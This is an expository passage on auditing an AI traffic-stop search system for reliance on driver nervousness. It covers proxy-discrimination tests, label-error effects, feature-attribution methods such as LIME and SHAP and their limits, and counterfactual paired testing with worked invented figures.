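These figures are similar to the earlier ones. 56% of carriers and 29% of other drivers are nervous, as are 80% of slow speakers, compared with 82% of drivers who show S. A system that flags slow speech flags innocent nervous drivers almost ten times as often as innocent calm ones. An auditor who compared only these rates would find it slightly worse than the system that flags on S, for which the ratio is nine. Yet among nervous drivers, 30% of slow speakers carry drugs, compared with only 5% of the rest, so the cue's predictive power does not come from nervousness. Slow speech reveals an overnight drive, which the court in *Jordan* counted towards suspicion.

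| Cue that triggers the flag | Association with nervousness (Datta and colleagues) | Is the cue an effect of nervousness? (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Does it predict drugs only through nervousness? (Prince and Schwarcz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.34 | Yes | Yes |
| Slow speech from tiredness | 0.13 | No | No |
| Trip cue T | Below 0.001 | No | No |

Datta and colleagues' measure gives slow speech a lower score than S because half of the nervous drivers do not speak slowly. Whether 0.13 counts as proxy use depends on the cut-off the auditor picks, and Datta and colleagues leave it to human judgement whether a proxy use is acceptable. Slow speech is not a proxy under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, because nervousness does not cause it. Tschantz doubts that a proxy must be an effect of the factor. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical costs could ask applicants whether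 they are willing to gather shopping carts. Willingness and low medical costs both come from good health, so neither causes the other, but willingness would still work well as a proxy.

Prince and Schwarcz would call the link between slow speech and nervousness a coincidence. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the idea with a hiring model that uses applicants' vocabulary. If education both widens vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the model will tend to disadvantage religious applicants, even though religion is not the reason vocabulary predicts qualifications.

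Of these definitions, Prince and Schwarcz's comes closest to the courts' complaint that nervousness is poor evidence of drugs. The distinction does little to help an innocent driver who is flagged after a sleepless night. It may also be hard to draw, because a real pause can come partly from nerves and partly from tiredness, and Prince and Schwarcz include proxies that are useful even partly because of the factor. Tschantz also notes that when two inputs predict an outcome equally well, ridge regression, a common method that keeps weights small, may give each of them half the weight. Either one can then look like a proxy for the other, and telling which is the proxy requires knowledge of the subject. Tschantz concludes that "proxy discrimination" names a cluster of related concerns and has no single correct definition.

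### A test for capacity

Lenders need to find proxies because US law bars them from using race or sex and their models may take in hundreds of inputs. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test that examines one input, or feature, at a time. Nirek Sharma works for Upstart Network, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

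The test has four steps:

1. Divide the feature's values into regions. A yes-or-no cue has two. A measurement such as pause length might have ten, each containing a tenth of the drivers.
2. Work out the share of people in each region who have the factor.
3. Take the highest of these shares as the feature's proxy capacity.
4. Call the feature a proxy if that share reaches Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the base rate, the share of the whole population with the factor, and B is the strength of evidence that the auditor demands. B is a Bayes factor, the share of people with the factor who fall in a region divided by the share of people without it who do. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region has the factor are B times the odds in the whole population, π/(1 − π). The threshold in the last step is these odds for the region, written as a share.

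Sharma rejects the simpler rule of calling a feature a proxy whenever some region reaches 95%, because it treats rare and common groups unequally. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If half the population belongs to the group, the starting odds are 1 to 1, and reaching 95% takes evidence of strength 19. If only 3% belong, the starting odds are about 1 to 32, and it takes evidence of strength 614. For a group that makes up 80% of the population, 4.75 is enough. Under this rule, a feature could therefore reveal a lot about who belongs to a small minority and still not be called a proxy.

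In the roadside example, 33% of drivers are nervous. S appears in 90% of nervous drivers and 10% of calm ones, a Bayes factor of 9. Of the 3,640 drivers with S, 2,970 (81.6%) are nervous, compared with 5.2% of drivers without S. The feature's capacity is the higher share, 81.6%. The threshold for B = 9 is (9 × 0.33) / (0.67 + 9 × 0.33), also 81.6%, so S just counts as a proxy. If the auditor set B = 19, the threshold would be 90.3% and S would not count as one. Sharma leaves the choice of B to the organisation and suggests comparing a feature with others that people have already agreed to accept, such as credit scores in lending, but no such benchmark exists for nervousness.

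Taking the highest share lets the test detect a revealing value that an average would hide. In one of Sharma's simulations, 20% of people belonged to the group, and its members were concentrated in one pocket of a feature's range. When the association was strong, the highest share averaged 86%, above the 82.6% threshold for B = 19. The correlation between feature and group was only 0.02, and the feature's AUC for predicting membership was 52%, barely better than guessing. But the highest of many shares tends to be too high by chance, especially in small regions, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval.

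The same issue arose in a 1994 sample of US census data. Weerts and colleagues had scored its features by mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The variable for a person's relationship to the householder scored 0.271 for sex, on a scale where 1 would mean the two were interchangeable. Sharma's test instead identified the values responsible, "husband" for men and "wife" for women.

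The result applies only to capacity, so it would be the same for the system that flags on S and the system that flags on T if both received S. The test also doesn't show why a feature predicts the outcome. Sharma considered a definition that takes this into account, close to Prince and Schwarcz's, but objected that under it a feature can be a proxy in one prediction task but not in another.

A greater problem for video is that features can reveal a factor jointly when none does so alone. Suppose that three independent cues each match nervousness 75% of the time. Each has a Bayes factor of 3, and 60% of the drivers who show any one of them are nervous. Together their Bayes factor is 27, and 93% of the drivers who show all three are nervous. At B = 19, each cue passes and the combination does not. A single dot in a video frame would reveal far less than any of these cues, so testing the raw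 inputs one by one would find nothing. Sharma acknowledges the limit and suggests, for language models, training a classifier to estimate group membership from the whole input. An auditor could do the same with the recordings. (Sharma also proposes a way to adjust a feature that fails, instead of deleting it.)

### Who counts as nervous

All of these calculations require knowing which drivers were nervous. Lenders can ask some customers about their race, but there is no official record of nervousness. The auditor would need people to rate the recordings, or a detector trained on such ratings or on drivers' reports of their own nervousness.

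Dutch researchers compared these sources in a mock job interview. They filmed 154 students answering three questions, then asked them to rate how nervous they had felt from 1 to 10. Six experienced recruiters watched the videos without sound and rated the students' nervousness. Their ratings had essentially no correlation with the students' own (−0.05), and the recruiters barely agreed with one another. A simple statistical model that used measurements of facial movement did better, with a correlation of 0.47. That figure is somewhat inflated because the final model was tested on the same students it had been fitted to.

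The recruiters seem to have looked for the wrong signs. They tended to rate students as more nervous when the students lowered their inner eyebrows or looked angry or sad, whereas students who reported feeling nervous opened their eyes wider, raised their eyebrows more often and kept their lips closed. There were only six recruiters, and they might have done better if they had heard the answers. A mock interview is also much less threatening than a roadside stop.

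The students' own reports may not be the right standard for a legal audit. The court in *Smart* wanted specific, observable facts that showed nervousness, which is closer to how nervous a driver looks than to how nervous the driver feels. If looking and feeling nervous are as weakly related on the road as they were in the interviews, a network could rely heavily on the first and hardly at all on the second, so the auditor has to say which one the audit measures.

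Errors in the labels can also reverse a finding. Suppose raters judge nervousness correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to S. An auditor applying Prince and Schwarcz's test looks only at drivers the raters called nervous, and finds that 17.5% of those with S carry drugs, compared with 8.2% of those without it. This difference arises only because the drivers without S are more likely to be calm people whom the raters misjudged, but it makes S appear to predict drugs for some reason other than its link to nervousness.

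Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, studied this problem for race, which US auditors often have to guess from names and addresses. They used the records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race, and matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same zip code. They then guessed each voter's race from first name, surname and location. 74% of the voters they labelled Black had reported being Black, and 86% of those they labelled White had reported being White.

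Based on voters' self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Xin and colleagues calculated how mislabelling alone would change this gap by giving every voter the average premium of their true group and then sorting them by the guessed labels. The group labelled Black included many white voters, so its average was only $2.08 above the true white average. The group labelled White included 140,000 Black voters, which raised its average to $0.37 above the true white average. The gap between the labelled groups was therefore only $1.71.

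But with the actual premiums and the guessed race labels, which a real audit would use, the gap rose to $3.42. In zip codes where one race predominates, the method makes more mistakes and tends to assign people to that race. Premiums in these data also depend on the zip code, so the labels picked up differences between places as well as between people. After adjusting for age, sex, local income, poverty and unemployment, the guessed labels still gave a larger gap than the true ones, $2.27 compared with $1.74. Guessed labels can therefore hide a disparity or exaggerate one, depending on how their errors relate to the outcome.

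Sharma's test includes a correction for uncertain labels, which lowers the threshold to the share that a true proxy would be expected to show. If raters are right 80% of the time, the share of drivers with S who are labelled nervous is 0.816 × 0.8 + 0.184 × 0.2, or 69%. This is below the original threshold of 81.6%, so S would wrongly not count as a proxy. The corrected threshold is also 69%, so S counts as a proxy again. The correction assumes that the labelling errors are unrelated to the feature being tested, and Sharma warns that it fails for zip codes when the race labels were guessed from addresses. Raters who treat long pauses as a sign of nervousness would create the same problem for an audit of pauses. The auditor must also know how often the labels are wrong, which lenders can learn from a sample of people whose race is known. There is no such sample for nervousness, only self-reports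 and observers' ratings, which may disagree.

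## Explaining one prediction by scoring its inputs

An auditor without labels for nervousness can start from a single flagged driver and ask which parts of the recording raised the estimate. Attribution methods score each input by how much it contributed to one prediction. The roadside system's operators might use the same methods to write their stated rationale, for instance by reporting that the rental agreement had the highest score.

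### Gradient maps

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes when one input changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. Training already requires this calculation for the weights, so repeating it for the inputs takes little computation. For an image, software displays the gradients as a map that is brightest where a small change would affect the output most.

A gradient describes only the effect of small changes in an input. Suppose a network's score rises by 0.1 for each second that a driver pauses, up to three seconds, and then stays level. For a driver who pauses for five seconds, the gradient is zero, although the pause has added 0.3 to the score. Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by comparing the case with a baseline. For images the baseline is often a black image, and here it is no pause. The method averages the gradient along a straight path from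 the baseline to the case and multiplies that average by the total change in the input. The gradient is 0.1 for the first three seconds and zero for the last two, an average of 0.06, so the pause scores 5 × 0.06 = 0.3.

Two other variants are meant to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network.

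### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs only the model's outputs. For an image, it has four steps:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar dots.
2. Make many copies and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which patches are visible, and use its weights as the scores.

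The formula only has to be right near the original image, so copies that resemble it count for more. If f(z) is the model's output for a copy z, and g(z′) is the formula's prediction from the list z′ of visible patches, LIME minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and σ sets how fast it shrinks. LIME also limits how many patches receive a score, so that a person can take in the result.

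For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted online posts into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The scores showed that the classifier depended on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%.

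"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that only the wolves had snow behind them. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing LIME's maps, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. This cue may have been unusually easy to find, because snow is easy to recognise and one of the ten photographs showed a husky in snow that the classifier had mistaken for a wolf.

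### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an attribution, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. The method reveals the inputs one at a time in a random order, notes how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over all possible orders. For n inputs, the score of input i is

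φᵢ = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

The sum covers every set A of inputs that leaves out i. |A| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(A) is the output expected when only those inputs are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in A come before i. The number of sets doubles with each extra input and passes a billion at 31 inputs, so software usually estimates the sum from a sample of them.

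Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their SHAP software on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores and the average output must add up to the model's output. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its score must not fall. The proof takes v as given, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the choice of v affects the scores.

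*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example. A model has two inputs, which are both 1 half the time and both 0 otherwise. The model outputs the first input and ignores the second. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the two inputs' scores must add up to the difference, 0.5.

The difficulty is deciding what output to expect when we know only that the second input is 1. One version of Shapley values draws the first input at random from all cases, which breaks its correlation with the second and gives an expected output of 0.5. The other version draws it only from cases where the second input is 1. The first input is then always 1 too, so the expected output is 1.

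| Known inputs | Expected output, correlation broken | Expected output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, so each score is the average of two changes. With the correlation broken:

first input: ½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 0.5

second input: ½ × [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0

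With the correlation respected, both inputs get the same score:

½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = 0.25

The version that respects the correlation therefore gives half the credit to an input that the model ignores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two versions serve different purposes. Breaking the correlation shows which inputs the model's output depends on ("true to the model"), while respecting it shows which inputs carry information about the output ("true to the data"). They trained a model to predict loan defaults and changed each applicant's highest-scoring inputs to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the scores came from breaking the correlation. Respecting the correlation worked better for finding which of 1,000 genes drove a simulated drug response, where the aim was to understand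 the biology rather than the model.

An auditor who wants to know what a network uses should generally break the correlation, as Janzing and colleagues recommend. But this tests the network on cases that never occur, such as inputs of 0 and 1 in the example, and its output may be erratic because it was not trained on them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the versions as controversial. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) treats credit for a merely correlated input as a fault, and proposes testing explanation methods by adding such an input.

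Breaking the correlation does not make a ranking of inputs reliable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proved that when inputs largely duplicate each other, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two equally good models rely on different duplicates, a faithful ranking has to differ between them. The top-ranked input under SHAP changed in 68% of 77 public datasets.

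### Factors that are not inputs

If the scoring method breaks correlations, a factor that is not an input gets no score. An auditor with labels for nervousness could add it as an extra column and score it with the version that respects correlations. Chen and colleagues did something similar with body-mass index, which they had left out of a model that predicted deaths. The index received credit because it was correlated with inputs such as waist size, and they suggest that this could help reveal dependence on an excluded factor.

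The invented search systems show that such a score can be trusted only as a measure of association, like the simpler measures of proxy capacity. The system that flags on the speech cue S flags 36.4% of all drivers and 90% of nervous ones, so for a nervous driver with S, nervousness scores ½ × [(0.9 − 0.364) + (1 − 1)] = 0.27. The same calculation gives 0.01 for the system that flags on the trip cue T. It gives 0.15 for the system that flags slow speech from tiredness, even though nervousness does not cause that slow speech.

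Without labels, the auditor has only a map of scores across the recording and must interpret it. High scores around a driver's mouth might come from a trembling lip, the movements of speech or skin colour. People may also misinterpret such maps, just as the recruiters misjudged nervousness in the mock interviews.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of LIME. If a classifier labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches can express the reason, since the tint is everywhere. A similar problem can arise with sound if LIME mutes short stretches of a recording to see what matters. Muting a silent pause changes almost nothing, so the pause gets a score near zero even if the network relies heavily on its length. Muting the words beside it makes the pause longer, so the words may get a high score instead.

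### Tests with planted signals

In successes such as the husky study, the researchers already knew the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined cases where the person looking at the explanation does not know the cue. They trained networks to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty.

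They then checked whether the networks had learned to rely on the planted factors. They took images that lacked the signal and that the network had not put in the class the signal accompanied in training. They then added the signal and called the share of images that switched to that class the spurious score. Models scoring above 0.85 counted as reliant, and models scoring below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal. This check is important because planting does not always work. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) added background sounds to the training recordings for five types of sound. Removing the background later made no significant difference in one of the five, which paired dogs with clocks.

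Adebayo and colleagues tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. There were three main measures:

- Known-signal detection compares a reliant model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that marks only the signal. High is good.
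- Cause for concern compares a reliant model's map with a normal model's map when the image lacks the signal. High is bad, because nothing in the map would alert anyone.
- False alarm compares the two models' maps when the image contains the signal. High is again bad, because the normal model's map would wrongly suggest reliance.

A variant of the last measure compares the normal model's map with the ideal one. The scores for the hand X-rays were:

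| Measure and signal | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection, tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Known-signal detection, blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern, tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Cause for concern, blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
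| Normal model against ideal map, tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps marked the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. Known-signal detection for the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.76 on the knees and from 0.71 to 0.88 on the dogs, while for the blur it did not exceed 0.35 on any task. An appendix table gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on blurred hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference. Results for the stripe resembled those for the tag.

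False alarms are a bigger problem for an auditor. Maps from normal models also marked the tag, even though those models did not rely on it. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better than the reliant model's did (0.76 against 0.71). A bright patch over the tag is therefore weak evidence of reliance unless the auditor can compare it with a map from a model known to be normal.

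Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the maps reliably revealed the reliance when the image lacked the signal. The cause-for-concern scores support this less clearly than the other results do. The scores were low for three of the four methods, which means that the two models' maps did differ. But an auditor usually has only one model, and an unfamiliar map is not obviously suspicious.

They also tested concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class is to a concept that the auditor defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe, but not the blur, when they tested for those concepts by name. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for reliant and normal models were statistically indistinguishable. The method was less prone to false alarms than the maps.

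Training-point ranking estimates which training images had the most influence on a prediction. When the test image contained the planted signal, the method ranked more training images with that signal near the top for reliant models, even when the signal was the blur. But the auditor has to pick a test image that contains the signal and notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A standard quality check, the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class, improved for reliant models.

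Finally, 200 people judged dog-breed classifiers with the help of SmoothGrad, concept activation, training-point ranking or the predictions alone. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Everyone rated whether they would recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

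| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, the explanations lowered the median rating of the reliant model from 4 to 3, so they made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject it. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation rejected it.

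### Whether the explanations carry a hidden signal

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations can contain evidence of reliance that people miss. They also criticised the similarity measures. In a synthetic check, maps of pure noise scored 0.97 on known-signal detection, almost as high as perfect maps. Adebayo and colleagues had found similarities near zero between random images, so the measure seems to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared.

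They replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, the detector, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a reliant model. The detector's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing gives 0.5. For each planted signal, they trained 100 reliant and 100 clean models to recognise computer-drawn shapes. They then trained the detector on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

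| Dataset and signal | Integrated Gradients | Training-point ranking | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| dSprites, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3dshapes, square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3dshapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On 3dshapes, the detector was at least 98% accurate with Integrated Gradients, even on images that lacked the signal and belonged to other classes. A person would see nothing suspicious in the maps for those images. On dSprites, its accuracy on such images was only 59% to 69%.

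The signal was unknown only in the sense that it could be missing from the image. Whoever builds the detector must already know the signal, plant it in many models and train just as many clean ones for the same task. For the roadside system, this would mean training dozens of networks that rely on nervousness and dozens that do not, which requires labels for nervousness and a way to prevent reliance on it. The experiments therefore show that the information exists, but they offer little help in extracting it to an auditor who has one network and no suspected signal.

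### An impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved a more general limit on methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would get alone.

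The theorem requires that the input can vary continuously around the case in question and that the baseline includes values further away. It also requires a family of possible models rich enough to behave in any chosen way near the case and to bend in simple ways elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the family has both. Someone who knows only the score therefore cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing when inferring how the model responds to that input.

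A variation on the pause example shows why. Suppose a network's score rises by 0.1 per second of pause up to three seconds and then falls by 0.1 per second. For a five-second pause, Integrated Gradients gives the pause 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, although a longer pause would lower the score. For a six-second pause it gives zero, although a slightly longer or shorter pause would change the score.

Real networks might behave better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They varied one input at a time, checked whether the output changed, and compared the result with the attribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests examined individual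 pixels, whereas an auditor would usually ask about a whole region, such as a tag.

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which correctly describes the effect of a small enough change. It is also compatible with the results of Cardozo and colleagues, because their detector had learned from many models of the same type and the theorem assumes no such knowledge. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs. In one of their examples, with ten inputs and a limit on how sharply the output can change, about 20,000 runs detect over 90% of meaningful responses with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

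### Newer methods

Several newer methods try to overcome the weaknesses of single maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up the scores within meaningful regions of many images. This revealed reliance on a shortcut that hardly affected accuracy, but someone has to divide the images into suitable regions first. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) addresses cues that people cannot see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a brain scan. It uses an automated numerical analysis, rather than inspection of individual maps, to pick out regions linked to a possible shortcut. The auditor still has to work out what the network detected there.

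*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) comes closest to solving the problem of a missing signal. Researchers trained a network on photographs in which a red patch marked the sheep, and it then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A standard map of that photograph could not show the patch because the photograph didn't contain one. The new method found the training image that most influenced the prediction and mapped which parts of it mattered, and the patch stood out. The method requires access to the training images, and a factor such as blur is far harder to recognise than a red patch.

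### Suspected and unsuspected cues

An attribution is most useful when the auditor can name a visible cue and locate it in the input. Suppose the roadside cameras print a unit number in the corner of every frame, and one drug squad supplied most of the recordings in which officers found drugs. The auditor would follow the advice of Adebayo and colleagues by choosing recordings that show that squad's number and mapping the score for "search". High scores on the number would support the suspicion. The auditor should then map the same recordings with a network trained without the numbers, because such a network's maps can also highlight a conspicuous tag.

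An auditor who has not thought of the unit number may look at recordings from other squads and see nothing odd, so normal-looking maps do not show that the network ignores the unit number. Operators can also choose which maps to publish.

Nervousness is a harder case than the unit number, even though the auditor already suspects it, because, like the blur, it has no clear boundary in the input. A map might show that the seconds around the driver's answer about Tampa raised the estimate, but not whether the answer or the hesitation raised it. To separate their effects, the auditor would have to change one and keep the other the same.

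## Changing a suspected factor and watching the decision

An auditor with editing software can change the driver's hesitation and leave the answer about Tampa the same. From one recording, the auditor makes two versions with the same words and trip details, one in which the driver seems calm and one in which the driver seems nervous. If the network flags only the nervous version, and nothing else differs, the driver's manner changed the decision. Such a paired test requires only permission to run the system on new inputs, but the auditor has to name the factor in advance. (Researchers also use paired tests to check the reasons that language models write.)

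### Counting the flips

Suppose an auditor edits 1,000 recordings and gets these invented results:

| | System flags the calm version | System passes the calm version |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the nervous version | 330 | 70 |
| System passes the nervous version | 30 | 570 |

The system flags 400 nervous versions and 360 calm ones, so the net effect of nervousness is 4 percentage points. To check whether chance could explain this, McNemar's test uses only the 100 pairs in which the decision flips. If nervousness made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two kinds of flip, divided by their total:

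(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

A hundred fair coin tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so 70 heads is four standard deviations above the average. Squaring that four gives the chi-squared statistic, 16. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the net effect runs from about 2 to 6 percentage points.

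Pairing makes the test more sensitive, because different drivers also have different trips, and that variation can hide a small effect. If the auditor had instead compared 1,000 calm drivers with 1,000 different nervous ones and found the same rates, 36% and 40%, the corresponding statistic would be only 3.4. That is below the usual cut-off of 3.84, which chance alone would exceed one time in twenty.

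McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but recordings of the same speaker are not, as the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) points out. If the 1,000 recordings came from only 50 drivers, the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling drivers, each with all of their recordings, instead of single recordings.

The net effect also understates how many drivers nervousness affects. The decision flipped for 100 drivers, or 10%, but the 30 flagged only when calm partly cancel out the 70 flagged only when nervous. If 50 had flipped each way, the net effect and McNemar's statistic would both be zero, even though the decision would still have changed for 100 drivers.

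The auditor should therefore look at who is in each group. Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, call these groups flipsets. In an artificial hiring dataset, they paired each woman with a similar man. Among the women whose outcome differed from their counterpart's, those the model hired tended to have much longer hair than those it rejected. If the two flipsets were the same size, the model would hire men and women at equal rates but could still disadvantage women with short hair.

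Some flips may have nothing to do with nervousness. If a driver's score is very close to the threshold, any small change can flip the decision, including traces left by the editing software. To estimate how often this happens, the auditor can make two calm versions of each recording and count the flips between them. If 60 in 1,000 flip, most of the 100 flips in the main test could be noise. The net effect would be more trustworthy, because noise should push about as many decisions one way as the other.

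When software has named inputs, a program can generate pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected factor. *Fairness Testing* (2017) introduced Themis, which generates test inputs and estimates how often changing a chosen characteristic, such as race, changes the output. Testing every possible input is infeasible, so Themis uses a sample, and the user sets the acceptable error. A program can't change nervousness in a recording this way, because nervousness isn't stored as a separate input.

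### Edits that change too much or too little

Speech researchers often make their pairs with text-to-speech software. *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) used synthetic voices that varied in gender, age or accent. Tam and Chen (2025), in *MedVoiceBias*, had software read out 170 clinical cases in 36 voices and asked six language models that accept audio whether the patient needed surgery. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B showed the largest difference by age, recommending surgery for 85.3% of the cases in young voices and 73.5% of the same cases in old voices.

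The voices differed in more than age, however. Recordings in old voices averaged 42.4 seconds, compared with 34.0 seconds for young voices, and speech-recognition software got 8.9% of the words wrong in old voices and 6.1% in young ones. Small errors in wording may strongly affect this model's decisions. It recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when given the original text, but in only 14.8% when given automatic transcripts of the recordings. Some of the apparent effect of age could therefore come from slower or less intelligible speech.

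*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* concludes that current tools for changing a voice inevitably alter other acoustic properties too. One reason is that accent, speaker traits, content and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) are often correlated in the representations that such software learns, as *Partial Accent-Control Editing in Frozen Speech Representations for Accent Conversion* (2026) notes. An edit that adds a tremor to a driver's voice might also make the driver sound older or shift the accent. The flipped decisions would then reflect reliance on age or ethnicity, but the auditor would attribute them to nervousness. To guard against this, the auditor can ask listeners to judge the speaker's age and accent in the original and edited recordings, and compare the recordings' length, sound quality and automatic transcripts.

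An edit can also be too weak. Tam and Chen found little difference in the models' recommendations between happy, sad, whispered and other styles of speech, but five of the six models identified the style no more than 17% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among six styles. They warn against reading the result as evidence that emotion does not affect the models. Checking whether a model can identify the style is also imperfect, because a model may respond to a sound it cannot name. One of the two models whose recommendations varied significantly with style identified it only 0.2% of the time.

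Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026), in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, tested separately whether models could detect a cue and whether they used it. They synthesised 189 sentences, each in two emotions, and asked models which of two replies suited the speaker's tone. They also asked the models to name the emotion, and to choose a reply when the text stated the emotion. Some models passed both of these additional tests on an item but still chose the wrong reply from the audio alone. These models could detect the cue but did not use it in the decision, which is the same gap as between proxy capacity and proxy use.

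The researchers also gave the task to seven students, who chose the intended reply between 54% and 72% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the emotion in many of these recordings may have been hard to hear. In longer conversations, for which the researchers had generated several versions of the important sentences and kept the best, people were right about 90% of the time.

For the roadside system, the auditor could run the same pairs through a network deliberately made to rely on nervousness. If that network's decisions do not flip either, the edits are probably too weak to reveal such reliance.

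### Edited cases that resemble no real driver

If the auditor edits only the sound, the edited video may show a driver speaking calmly while his hands shake. Networks can behave erratically on such unfamiliar combinations, so a changed decision would be weak evidence of how the system treats real drivers.

FlipTest avoids this by comparing cases that resemble real ones. It uses optimal transport, which pairs the members of two groups so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. Computing the exact pairing takes too long for large datasets, so Black and colleagues trained a neural network to generate a realistic counterpart for each person. For traffic stops, the method would pair each nervous driver with a calm one who made a similar trip.

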